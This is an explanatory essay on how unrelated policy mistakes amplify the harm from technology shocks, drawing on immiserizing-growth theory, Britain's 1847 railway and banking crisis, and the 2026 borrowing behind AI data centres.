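# How Unrelated Policy Mistakes Amplify the Harm from Rapid AI Progress

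## How a policy mistake can multiply the damage of a technology shock

A new technology can do far more damage in a country that has also made an unrelated policy mistake. The mistake might be a rule that limits what a central bank can do in a panic, or an electricity market that lets wholesale prices move freely while household prices stay fixed. With the technology alone, some workers might have lost their jobs and some investors their savings, and the mistake alone might have done little harm each year, or none that anyone noticed. Together they can cause a depression or a wave of bankruptcies. Economists and historians have studied such combinations in railways, farming and power supply. The question matters again because artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading quickly through economies whose laws on credit, unemployment pay and electricity were written before it existed.

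A *technology shock* is a rapid change in what people can produce, or at what cost, because of a new technology. With AI, this change comes mostly through *diffusion*, the adoption of the technology by firms, governments and households. A model has little effect on wages or prices until people use it, though companies' borrowing to build it can cause trouble earlier.

A *policy mistake* is a law, rule or decision whose results were harmful, even if it looked reasonable at the time. This definition is hard on officials, who could not see the results in advance. It also invites circular reasoning, because any rule in force during a disaster can look like a mistake afterwards. To guard against this, we can ask what the rule would have done without the shock, and often it would have done very little. This condition is called *policy fragility*, where an existing rule or arrangement works in normal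 times but would make a large shock worse.

A policy mistake is *unrelated* if lawmakers adopted the policy for reasons other than the new technology, usually before anyone could see the technology's effects. For example, a bankruptcy code that fails when AI companies default would be an unrelated mistake, but a badly drafted AI law would not.

### A formula for amplification

*Amplification* is the harm from shock and mistake together, minus the harm each would have caused alone. Write D for damage, measured against a world that has neither the shock nor the mistake:

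amplification = D(shock and mistake) − D(shock alone) − D(mistake alone)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shock alone would have destroyed $2 billion of output, the policy mistake alone $3 billion, and the two together $9 billion. The amplification is the remaining $4 billion, which is lost only when the shock and the mistake occur together. Repealing the policy in time would have saved $7 billion, and avoiding the shock would have saved $6 billion. These savings add up to $13 billion, more than the whole loss, because each includes the same $4 billion. When people disagree about whether the technology or the policy caused a crisis, they are often both attributing that $4 billion to the cause they blame.

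Amplification can also be zero or negative. A rule that slows the use of a machine may be wasteful in ordinary years but reduce the harm when the machine arrives. And because new technology usually brings gains, D(shock alone) can itself be negative. Suppose an invention alone would have made a country $5 billion richer, a bad rule alone would have cost it $3 billion, and the two together left it no richer or poorer. Amplification is then 0 − (−5) − 3 = $2 billion. Nobody would remember this as a disaster, because the harm consists of gains the country never received.

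### When progress makes a country poorer

*Immiserizing Growth* (Bhagwati 1958) showed that growth can leave a country poorer by lowering the price of its exports. Suppose a country exports 100 tons of a crop at $10 a ton and earns $1,000 for imports. Better seed raises exports to 120 tons, but the world price drops to $8, and the country earns $960. Bhagwati's conditions were strict. Either foreign buyers must respond so weakly to lower prices that extra exports earn less, or growth must shrink the home industries that compete with imports. The danger also grows when consumers and producers at home cannot easily switch to other goods.

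The trade economist Harry Johnson showed in 1967 that better technology in an industry protected by a tariff can lower a country's real income, a result that opens his chapter *Two Notes on Tariffs, Distortions and Growth*. Suppose a worker makes $100 worth of goods for export. In the protected industry she could make goods worth $80 at world prices, which would sell for $96 at home because of a 20% tariff, so she stays where she is. Then an invention raises what she could make there to $90 at world prices, or $108 at home. She moves and earns $8 more, but the country now produces $90 worth of goods at world prices instead of $100. National income falls because the government loses more in tariff revenue on the imports her goods replace than she gains in pay.

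| What the worker makes, at world prices | No tariff | 20% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | $100 of exports | $100 of exports |
| After the invention | $100 of exports | $90 of the protected good |

Neither the invention nor the tariff reduces output by itself, though tariffs do cost shoppers something. Together they reduce output by $10, and that entire loss is amplification.

Her move makes the country poorer only if the invention raises her output to between about $83 and $100. Below $83, she would not move, because her output would sell for less than $100 even behind the tariff. Above $100, her move would make the country richer. The overall effect also depends on how many people move and how many already make the protected good. Suppose ten people already make it because they have no skill at export work, and three people move. The ten each produce $10 more, the three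 each produce $10 less, and the country gains $70. Without the tariff it would have gained $100, so the amplification is still $30 even though the country has grown richer.

Bhagwati generalised both cases in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (1969). A distortion is any rule or market failure that keeps prices out of line with true costs. It causes a loss even without growth, and growth can increase that loss. Let G be the gain that growth would bring under ideal policies, L₀ the loss from the distortion before growth, and L₁ the loss afterwards. The country ends up poorer when L₁ − L₀ is larger than G. In the amplification formula, everything cancels except L₁ − L₀, so amplification is the increase in the loss from the distortion. Bhagwati showed that growth can impoverish a country under every kind of distortion he classified but, a few special cases aside, cannot impoverish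 one that follows ideal policies before and after growth. He also allowed for a tariff that exists as a "historic accident", which is close to what *unrelated* means here.

Growth that leaves a country poorer looks rare. Brock and Turnovsky note that much of the interest in the theory came from countries that were industrialising behind tariffs. Tokarick (2016), in *Should Countries Worry About Immiserizing Growth?*, tested it by modelling twenty developing countries and giving each economy 1% more labour, or 1% more capital in one of five sectors. Only Tunisia lost, in one of the six experiments, and it lost $1.4 million. The loss came from extra capital in primary products, where tariffs averaged 41.2%, compared with 11.8% on manufactures. It shrank when Tokarick raised the lower tariff to match the higher one. An invention might behave differently from the extra capital and labour in these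 simulations, but the results are a reason not to assume that every bad policy makes growth impoverishing. A policy mistake can still greatly amplify the harm from a technology shock while the country's total income rises.

### Four channels

Tariffs are a mild example because they only move people into the wrong work. A policy mistake can also magnify a technology shock through four channels that do more harm, and several may operate in the same crisis.

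Borrowing can spread the damage of a technology shock, and bad policy can make this worse. When a new technology disappoints, investors who used their savings lose what they put in, but those who borrowed still owe the full debt after the asset behind it has lost value. Lenders call in loans and borrowers sell whatever they can, which lowers asset prices and hurts people who never invested in the technology. These losses grow when rules let debt build up unseen or prevent lending during a panic.

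Rules that block adjustment can also multiply the damage. A technology shock changes what is scarce, and an economy adapts by changing prices, moving workers and building new capacity. A law that fixes a price or makes hiring risky prevents some of this adjustment, which leads to shortages or queues for jobs.

New machines concentrate losses on particular people, and a lack of insurance spreads those losses to others. People without cover spend less, so the shops and landlords who depend on them also lose income. Even where insurance exists, it may not cover the people the technology affects, because lawmakers wrote the rules for the job losses of an earlier time.

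The last channel is misdiagnosis by officials. In the first years of data, a change in productivity looks a lot like weak demand, a boom, or a statistical error, so officials may raise interest rates when they should hold them, or the reverse. The word *unrelated* fits this channel less well than the others, because the shock helps cause the mistake. This channel still belongs with them when officials misread the data because of habits and models they formed before the technology arrived.

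### Risk factors and accumulative risk

Writers on catastrophic risk call a similar idea an existential risk factor. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord separated dangers that could destroy humanity's future directly, such as an asteroid, from conditions that make such an outcome more likely. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, an entry on a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, uses his term for these conditions and "security factor" for anything that lowers the risk. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that removing all chance of such a war would remove about a tenth of the total risk over the coming century. He puts that total at one in six, so the war accounts for about one chance in sixty. He added that the contributions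 of several factors need not sum to the whole, since they overlap. The 7 and the 6 add up to more than 9 for the same reason.

Ord also gave a reason to doubt stories about two disasters striking together. If each has a one in a hundred chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in ten thousand, so a joint disaster must be far worse than a single one to deserve much attention. This argument applies much less to policy fragility than to two rare events coinciding, because when a bad rule is already in force, only the shock is uncertain. The two can also be correlated, as when a technology boom encourages careless lending that later makes the bust worse.

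In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. On the *decisive* path, one superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that quickly reaches every part of society. On the *accumulative* path, smaller AI harms from many sources spread through particular sectors and reinforce one another, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In her scenario for 2040, fake media, mass surveillance and job losses have already weakened societies when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents.

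Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she attaches no probabilities to it. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Another is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which she considers a reason to build better monitoring. Such monitoring would be difficult. Unrelated policy mistakes are easier to monitor because a government can review its own laws before a shock comes. In her account AI does most of the weakening, whereas a flawed currency law or power-market rule was already a weakness before the technology appeared. The historical episodes on record were far less severe than the collapse she describes.

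AI models improved fast through 2026, but businesses' use of them is rising more slowly. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. Among firms with 250 or more staff, the share has reached 40.7%, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Effects lag further behind. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity at their own firms over three years.

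*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Such a lag gives governments time. Computers raised productivity faster than steam did, and Kishtainy thinks AI may do so faster than either steam or electricity.

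### Finding amplification in history

Only one of the worlds in the formula happens. A historian sees the country that had both the shock and the mistake, and has to estimate the outcomes in the others. The usual method is to find places that had the same shock but not the same policy. Suppose two neighbouring countries adopt the same machine in the same decade, and only one has the bad rule. If the country with the rule loses 9 units and the other loses 2, the difference of 7 includes both the harm the rule does without a shock and the amplification. To separate them, the historian also needs a place or period that had the rule but no shock. If the rule caused a loss of 3 there, the amplification is 4. Economists who study European unemployment after 1970 do this statistically for many countries at once.

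Each step in this comparison can go wrong. The shock may hit the two countries unequally, or a panic in one may spread to the comparison country and make its policy look worse than it was. The most serious problem is that a country already in difficulty may have chosen a different policy because of it. The comparison is therefore more reliable when the policy is unrelated to the technology. If lawmakers passed the rule years earlier to settle some other dispute, whether a country had it when the shock hit is closer to chance.

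Comparisons within a single episode also can't correct for people's tendency to write about disasters. Suppose a new technology coincided with a bad rule fifty times in two centuries, and five of those cases ended in catastrophe. A historian who starts from the famous crises will find strong amplification in all five, though the true rate is one in ten. Famous episodes are good evidence of how amplification works and how bad it can get, but not of how often it happens.

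Development economists have a better way to choose cases. They use Bhagwati's phrase "immiserizing growth" in a different sense from his, to mean growth that brings little or nothing to the poorest, and they first count how often it occurs. Paul Shaffer, in *Immiserizing Growth*, puts such growth at between 15% and 35% of cases, depending on the dataset. A 2017 paper, also titled *Immiserizing Growth*, sets out a plan to select countries from whole cross-country datasets before studying them closely. No comparable list of technology shocks and policy mistakes exists, so the next best approach is to include episodes in which the harm stayed small and ask the same questions about every case.

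Four questions help compare a bank panic with a power shortage. The first is what share of the credit, workforce or power supply depended on the faulty rule when the shock came. Even when that share is small, the people in it can be ruined. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked eighteen hours a day as their wages collapsed, while output per worker in Britain rose.

Credit can fail in days, but machines take years to drive people out of a farming county, which leaves time to notice the harm.

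In Bhagwati's theory, the remedy for a rule that is itself the distortion is to remove it. In practice, how quickly a remedy can take effect depends largely on whether an official can suspend the rule with a letter, a legislature has to pass a new law, or engineers have to build a power station first.

Repealing a bad rule prevents new damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. A money market may recover within weeks of repeal, but a family that lost its land or its trade under the rule can stay poorer for decades.

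## Britain's railway boom and the Bank Charter Act, 1844–1847

Before railways, coal carried by road doubled in price within about a dozen miles of the mine, even on good roads (Odlyzko, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, 2010). Railways made transport much cheaper. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies investment booms, estimates in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012) that people invested about £70 million in railways in the mid-1830s and eventually earned more than they would have from government bonds.

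By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and many engineers thought the network was nearly complete. Then two good harvests restored money and confidence after a long depression. Enthusiasts began to expect 20,000 to 30,000 miles of line, about the length of the country's toll roads. Railway share prices more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. By then promoters had submitted 562 new schemes to Parliament (Quinn and Turner 2020, *Democratising Speculation*).

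Private investors supplied almost all the capital, but a railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Promoters filed their plans by the end of November. Committees of MPs then spent months hearing arguments for and against each line, but hardly anyone asked what all the lines together could earn.

Ministers also made railway shares look safer. William Gladstone's first draft of the Railway Regulation Act of 1844 would have capped shareholders' returns and let the state buy very profitable lines. After the companies protested, he promised that neither would happen to new lines for at least 21 years. Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller (2024), in *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices*, found that 58.7% of the rise in railway shares from January 1844 to August 1845 came around days with news of this and other liberal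 economic laws. Other good news may have arrived on the same days, so the figure is probably an upper limit on the laws' effect.

### Shares on instalment

A buyer of a new railway share paid only a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the directors "called" for it. A typical share had a face value of £20 and a deposit of £1. If investors later valued the fully paid share at £21, the buyer had doubled her money. If they valued it at £19, she had lost her deposit and still owed £19. Buying a share therefore meant promising to pay later, as AI companies now do when they sign leases on unfinished data centres. Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that these shares worked like derivatives, which multiply gains and losses. They also allowed promoters to launch many schemes at once, and the later calls pushed prices down.

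Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but spending kept rising for two more years as companies built the lines and called on shareholders for further payments. The table gives Odlyzko's figures, and the last column is calculated from his estimates of gross domestic product (GDP).

| Year | Miles Parliament authorised | Railway investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
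| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |

In 1847 railways took half of all investment in the country, and about twice as many men were building them as were serving in the British Army. Many shareholders no longer wanted to spend the money, but they paid because a line would earn a little if finished and nothing if abandoned.

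Odlyzko thinks investors could have seen the losses coming. Railways took in £6 million in 1845, and he calculates that the plans made sense only if revenue reached about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. That would have been a tenth of GDP, and as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Investors could also have checked the plans as companies had in the 1830s, by hiring "traffic takers" to count the goods and passengers already using roads and canals. The traffic takers' forecasts had been good.

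The economic historian Gareth Campbell judges the investors less harshly. He argues that railway shares were priced sensibly given the dividends of the time, as a 2011 post titled *Railway Mania* explains. He considers the investors short-sighted because they expected a recent rise in profits to last. *Railway Mania*, a website that hosts his papers, adds that most of the capital came from experienced people, often with local knowledge. The two men disagree about how foolish the investors were, but on either account the lines would have disappointed their owners whatever the Bank of England did.

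### The Bank Charter Act

Parliament passed the Bank Charter Act in 1844 for reasons unrelated to railways. The Bank of England was then a private company that issued banknotes, held the government's account and lent to merchants and banks. Many people blamed the crises of 1825 and 1837 on banks printing too many notes. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, therefore limited the Bank to £14 million of notes backed by securities. It had to back any additional notes with gold of equal value.

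The Act also split the Bank in two. An Issue Department exchanged notes for gold. A Banking Department took deposits and made loans like any other bank, and kept a reserve of notes to pay its depositors. Every note was either in that reserve or with the public, so:

note reserve = £14 million + gold − notes held by the public

Peel and his supporters expected a loss of gold to correct itself. If Britain imported too much, people would swap notes for gold to pay foreigners. With fewer notes in circulation, interest rates would rise, prices would fall and the gold would come back.

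In practice the Banking Department kept the Act from working as intended, as Bank of England economists Huang and Thomas explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*. It cut its lending rate from 4% to 2.5% to win business, which helped feed the boom in railway shares. It could also keep lending while gold left the country. The public then held as many notes as before, and the loss of gold reduced only the department's reserve of notes. If people panicked and wanted more notes, the reserve could run out while the Bank still had plenty of gold in its vault.

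All of this happened in 1847. The figures below are in millions of pounds and come from *The Gold Standard and the Bank of England in the Crisis of 1847* (Dornbusch and Frenkel, 1984).

| 1847 | Gold backing notes | Notes held by the public | Note reserve | Reserve as share of deposits | Bank's lending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 14.3 | 20.0 | 8.2 | 46% | 3.1% |
| 17 April | 8.8 | 20.2 | 2.6 | 20% | 5.3% |
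| 5 June | 9.4 | 18.3 | 5.1 | 32% | 5.2% |
| 23 October | 7.9 | 20.3 | 1.6 | 12% | 8.1% |
| 24 December | 11.6 | 17.8 | 7.8 | 45% | 5.7% |

Between January and mid-April the Bank lost £5.5 million of gold, yet the public held slightly more notes than before. The reserve fell by £5.7 million.

### April and October 1847

The gold went to pay for food after harvests failed in Britain and Ireland. Imports rose from £87 million in 1846 to £112 million in 1847, and the trade deficit doubled to about £42 million. Railways probably drained little gold, since most of the money went to labourers and suppliers at home, but they reduced the supply of short-term loans. Savings that might have financed a merchant's cargo for three months went into embankments that nobody could turn back into cash. John Stuart Mill, an economist and railway investor, blamed the crisis on foreign payments together with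 railway companies' calls on shareholders for capital.

The Bank let its reserve shrink all winter. In April it raised its rate to 5%, limited how much it would lend against even the soundest bills (merchants' promises to pay within a few months) and refused to renew loans. For some days merchants could not borrow at all, and the rate on the best bills reached 9% to 12%. Dornbusch and Frenkel write that the Bank acted "too late, and (therefore) too vigorously". The panic passed when high interest rates drew gold back and the emperor of Russia ordered a large purchase of securities, including British government bonds.

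Then a good harvest in 1847 brought the price of wheat down from 102 shillings a quarter (about eight bushels) at the end of May to under 50 shillings in mid-September. Many merchants who had agreed to buy at the high prices defaulted. Their failures forced several provincial banks and discount houses (firms that dealt in merchants' bills) to close, as Huang and Thomas recount, and people everywhere tried to turn deposits into Bank of England notes.

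The Bank's gold stayed between £8.3 million and £8.4 million that month, but its note reserve halved in two weeks. By 23 October the reserve was smaller than the deposits of London's bankers alone, and there is some evidence that the bankers threatened to withdraw their money. Sir Charles Wood, the chancellor of the exchequer, heard of borrowers paying 60% a year for one-day loans.

On 25 October Wood and Lord John Russell, who had succeeded Peel as prime minister, wrote to the Bank. They recommended that it lend more, at 8% or above, and promised to ask Parliament to protect the directors if they broke the Act. Merchants had told Wood that this would be enough: "We do not want notes, but only to know where we can get them".

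They were right, and the panic ended almost at once. Dornbusch and Frenkel write that the Bank issued £400,000 of notes above the limit, but Huang and Thomas say it never needed to break the limit. The evidence favours Huang and Thomas, because no weekly return showed the reserve below £1.1 million. When ministers withdrew the permission on 23 November, they also wrote that the Bank had not broken the law. By Christmas the Bank's gold had risen to £12.2 million.

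### Was the Act to blame?

Samuel Jones Loyd, a banker and the Act's leading defender, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not worsened the panic. The governor of the Bank, James Morris, said the Bank had never been in danger. Borrowers were repaying £1.5 million a week, he argued, so if the Bank had lent only £100,000 a day, its reserve would have grown by £900,000 a week. His arithmetic is correct, but the Bank would have had to turn away most of the merchants who sought credit during the panic. A House of Lords committee concluded that the Act had "materially aggravated" the crisis. Peel blamed the Bank for raising rates too late.

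Dornbusch and Frenkel support both criticisms, attributing the April panic to the Bank's timing and the October panic mainly to the Act. In their model, a smaller reserve normally means that the Bank has lent more, so credit is easy. But below some point, depositors start to doubt that they can get notes and rush to withdraw them. The money supply then shrinks as the reserve falls, interest rates rise, and the system can collapse unless something restores confidence. A promise of unlimited notes does that even if nobody uses it. The steady gold stock and the quick recovery are good evidence for this account of October.

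Campbell's site similarly describes the government's policies during the boom as mostly ineffective, and says the bolder ones it adopted in the middle of the crisis worked best. Odlyzko attributes the violent swings of the British economy between 1830 and 1850 mostly to harvests, and thinks the gold standard in general played only a minor part. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a country with £8 million of gold in its central bank nearly ran out of paper money.

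### Famine relief in Ireland

Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, and within six years more than a quarter of the population had died or emigrated. About a million people died. In the spring of 1847, long before the famine ended, Russell's government cut its spending on relief.

The usual explanation is *laissez-faire*, the belief that governments should leave markets alone. The Cambridge historian Charles Read challenged it in *Laissez-faire, the Irish famine, and British financial crisis* (2015) and in a book, *The Great Famine in Ireland and Britain's financial crisis* (2022). According to a notice of the book in the Marjorie Deane Foundation's *Alumni update* (2022), the trouble began with the budget of February 1847, which combined unfunded tax cuts with heavy borrowing for Irish relief. Markets panicked, and the government reversed course and cut spending.

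According to Middleton's (2024) review of the book, Read argues that Russell could not borrow all he wanted from investors and was too weak in Parliament to raise the money in other ways. Ministers publicly cited economic principle because admitting weakness would have finished them politically, but their private letters were about money and votes. Read blames Loyd, more than any relief official, for the flaws in the financial system. He also compares Ireland with Mauritius, a British colony that faced possible famine at the same time and avoided disaster under different financial policies. Middleton finds the case compelling but expects famine specialists to dispute it.

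Historians who stress ideology have reason to doubt Read's account. Ministers said in public that they believed in laissez-faire, and a shortage of money doesn't explain why they chose to save it by cutting relief for the starving. The financial crisis was also over by Christmas, yet the government did not restart relief on the earlier scale. Bond yields count against Read's account too. The yield on consols, the main British government bond, rose only from 3.2% in January to 3.5% in April, so borrowing had become more expensive but not ruinous, though a large new loan might have cost more.

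Read's account explains the timing better, because the same ministers, with the same beliefs, had been borrowing heavily for relief a few weeks before they cut it. Probably the crisis forced them to make a choice and their ideology made it easier to choose cuts.

### The bust with a flexible note issue

The amplification formula has two causes, but the 1847 crisis had three: the railway boom, the Bank Charter Act's note rule and a failed harvest. The simplest way to apply the formula is to assume the harvest fails in every scenario and vary only the other two.

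Even with a flexible note issue, railway shareholders would still have lost most of what they lost. Their shares fell for two years before the October panic and for two years after it, because the lines cost more and earned less than expected. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares originally priced at £50, which had once reached £120 and stood at £20 at the end of 1849. Merchants would have suffered too, since Britain had financial panics in 1825 and 1836, before the Act.

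Under the Act but without the railway boom, gold would still have left the country to pay for food, and the corn merchants would still have failed. Credit would have been easier without the £44 million spent on railways in a single year, so the run might never have reached the banks, but that is a guess.

The amplification is the harm beyond these losses. In Britain it was mainly the failure of solvent firms that could not borrow for a few weeks in the autumn. This harm is hard to measure. GDP fell by 4% between 1847 and 1848, but wholesale prices fell by 15%, so the country probably produced no less. Railway building helped, with £33 million of spending in 1848. Odlyzko cites an argument that this work kept Britain out of the depression and revolutions that struck continental Europe. The amplification inside Britain was therefore probably modest, largely because two ministers could lift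 the rule with a letter. Governments did the same in 1857 and 1866, and Huang and Thomas think the expectation of another letter helped calm markets in 1878 and 1890.

If Read is right about Ireland, this estimate could change completely, because some of the famine's deaths would belong in it and would outweigh everything else. Nobody can say how many, because the cut in relief caused only some of the deaths and the Act was only one cause of the cut. A looser note rule would also have helped less in the spring than in October, because gold was leaving the country in the spring and extra notes would have made it leave faster. But the Bank still had more than £9 million, so it could have tightened more gently and given the Treasury more time to borrow.

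### What the railways left behind

Companies built only about 4,000 miles of the lines that Parliament approved during the boom. Together with the older lines, these gave Britain what Odlyzko considers the best transport network in the world at the time. The enthusiasts were roughly right about its eventual size but expected it some seventy years too soon. The network passed 20,000 miles in the early twentieth century, and in 1905 railways in Britain and Ireland earned £109 million, or 6% of GDP.

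People at the time thought the railway network was wasteful, and modern observers agree. Odlyzko (2016) doubts that the government would have planned a better one. Few people in the 1840s understood how economies grow, so central planners would probably have made the same mistakes as investors and built an even less efficient system.

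## AI borrowing and fragile credit markets in 2026

The companies behind the AI boom have promised to pay trillions of dollars later, and most of these promises do not yet appear in their accounts as debt. Much of the money for Britain's railways began as similar promises by shareholders. If AI earns less than investors expect, they will lose money under any laws, but how far the losses spread depends on rules about accounting, investment funds, banks and public borrowing. Officials mostly adopted these rules for other reasons.

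### Paying for a data centre

A developer who wants to build a data centre first looks for a tenant, ideally a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run the largest cloud data centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs $10 billion and a hyperscaler agrees to rent it for fifteen years. The developer puts in $1 billion and borrows $9 billion. Even if the developer has little money of its own, lenders agree because the rent will come from one of the richest companies in the world.

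Senior lenders provide $7 billion and have first claim on the rent and the property. Junior lenders provide $2 billion at a higher interest rate and are paid only after the senior lenders. If the tenant leaves and the property sells for $8.5 billion, the developer loses its $1 billion, the junior lenders lose $500 million and the senior lenders lose nothing. If it sells for $6 billion, the junior lenders lose everything and the senior lenders lose $1 billion.

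The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), first looked closely at this kind of finance in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. In *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*, the journalist Lichtenberg (2026) reports the Fed's finding that owners of the riskier slices include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which are American funds that lend to mid-sized firms. Much of this is *private credit*, meaning loans that investment funds make to companies outside banks and public bond markets.

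Meta used a joint venture to build its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the venture, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The project's bonds had a strong A+ rating but paid 6.58%, a high rate for bonds with that rating. Under the deal, announced in October 2025, Meta committed to a lease of only four years, with options to renew. It also promised the venture a capped payment if it left within sixteen years and the site had lost value. Lenders are therefore relying on Meta's credit for much longer than four years.

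Chips lose value faster than buildings, so lenders want protection on chip loans too. Makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, often guarantee a resale value. For example, an AI company might borrow to buy $1 billion of GPUs, with the maker promising that they will still be worth $400 million in three years. If they then sell for only $150 million, the maker owes $250 million. The maker pays nothing while demand is strong, but has to pay when old chips are cheap, which is probably also when few customers want new ones.

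Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the maker's chips, the maker reports $10 billion of sales. Outsiders can't tell how many chips the customer would have bought if it had needed to raise the money elsewhere. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned that in such deals a firm's reported demand "is partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions", according to Lichtenberg's article on the ECB. Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, owns stakes in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Alphabet, Google's owner, and Amazon have reported income from the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic.

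A supplier can have good reason to lend to its customers, since it may understand their business better than a bank does. But if AI disappoints, the supplier will lose sales, the value of its shares in those customers and the money it has guaranteed, all at about the same time.

### Adding up the promises

By October, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing", the Fed's usual term for AI. That was about five times the total for all of 2023. This debt's share of investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from under 6% in 2023 to about 31%. *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, points out that the Fed uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, in one passage.

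In estimates published on 26 November, the Bank of England said it expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

| Amount | What it measures | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
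| Over $680 billion | AI-related debt issued by October 2026 | Federal Reserve |
| Over $1.1 trillion | AI-related public debt still outstanding | Federal Reserve |
| About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies | Federal Reserve |
| Over $3 trillion | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees at the same seven | Federal Reserve |
| Close to $1 trillion | Exposure of the largest US banks | Federal Reserve |
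| Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers' bonds, forecast for all of 2026 | Bank of England |
| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments together | Bank of England |
| Over $4 trillion | Off-balance-sheet commitments alone, at eight companies | European Central Bank |

Adding these figures together would count the same money several times. The bonds that companies issued this year are also part of the debt outstanding. The Fed's $800 billion and $3 trillion add up to roughly the Bank of England's $4 trillion, which suggests that both central banks are mostly counting the same obligations. The ECB's figure for commitments alone is higher, partly because its sample and methods differ. Its sample includes Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power from the other companies in the sample, so one data centre could appear twice in the ECB's total, once as a cloud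 company's lease and again as Anthropic's promise to buy computing from that company.

The $3 trillion is also a maximum. About $1 trillion of it is rent on leases that have not started. The rest consists of guarantees, which may never fall due, and take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. The Fed adds up future payments without discounting them, and warns that the result is "not directly comparable" with debt. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for fifteen years counts as $15 billion, but a company could cover it by investing about $9.7 billion today at 6% interest.

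The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' bonds at about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance. The Fed's figure is 31%, but it covers a wider group of AI borrowers and leaves financial companies out of the comparison.

### If AI disappoints

If AI revenue grew more slowly than companies planned, hyperscalers would sign fewer leases and let short ones lapse, so developers would struggle to refinance their loans. Some projects could fail even if demand held up, because a data centre that waits years for a power connection earns no rent while its debts accrue interest. Junior lenders would take the first losses. AI companies that could not pay for their chips would hand them back, and chipmakers would have to honour their guarantees.

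The hyperscalers would also have to start paying for buildings they no longer needed. The ECB expects that all the borrowing behind the construction would then slowly show up in the hyperscalers' own accounts and weaken their credit ratings. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had designed to stay outside its accounts. Those vehicles depended on short-term borrowing, and Citigroup rescued them within months of that market seizing up. Most data-centre leases run for years, so the hyperscalers' losses should arrive much more slowly.

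Only some of this harm would be amplification. Shareholders would lose a great deal under any set of rules, as railway shareholders did, and so would the junior lenders who accepted the risk for a higher return. Amplification begins when the losses reach people with no stake in AI, such as a small manufacturer that can't renew a loan because its lender is short of cash.

In November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds (lightly regulated funds that often borrow heavily) made the fall worse by selling to reduce their debts, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets. The episode was a small test of how markets cope with falling share prices. It provides less evidence about defaults, because hyperscalers were still paying all their bills that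 week.

### If AI succeeds

Lenders could also lose money if AI works very well. Software companies are among the biggest borrowers from private credit funds, and by most estimates they make up about a fifth of business development companies' loans. A software firm has few buildings or machines for a lender to seize, so repayment depends on customers renewing their subscriptions. If customers can use AI agents to write a replacement, or just threaten to, the firm has to cut its prices while its debt stays the same.

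In February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028 about where this could lead. They called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI and put the savings into more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too.

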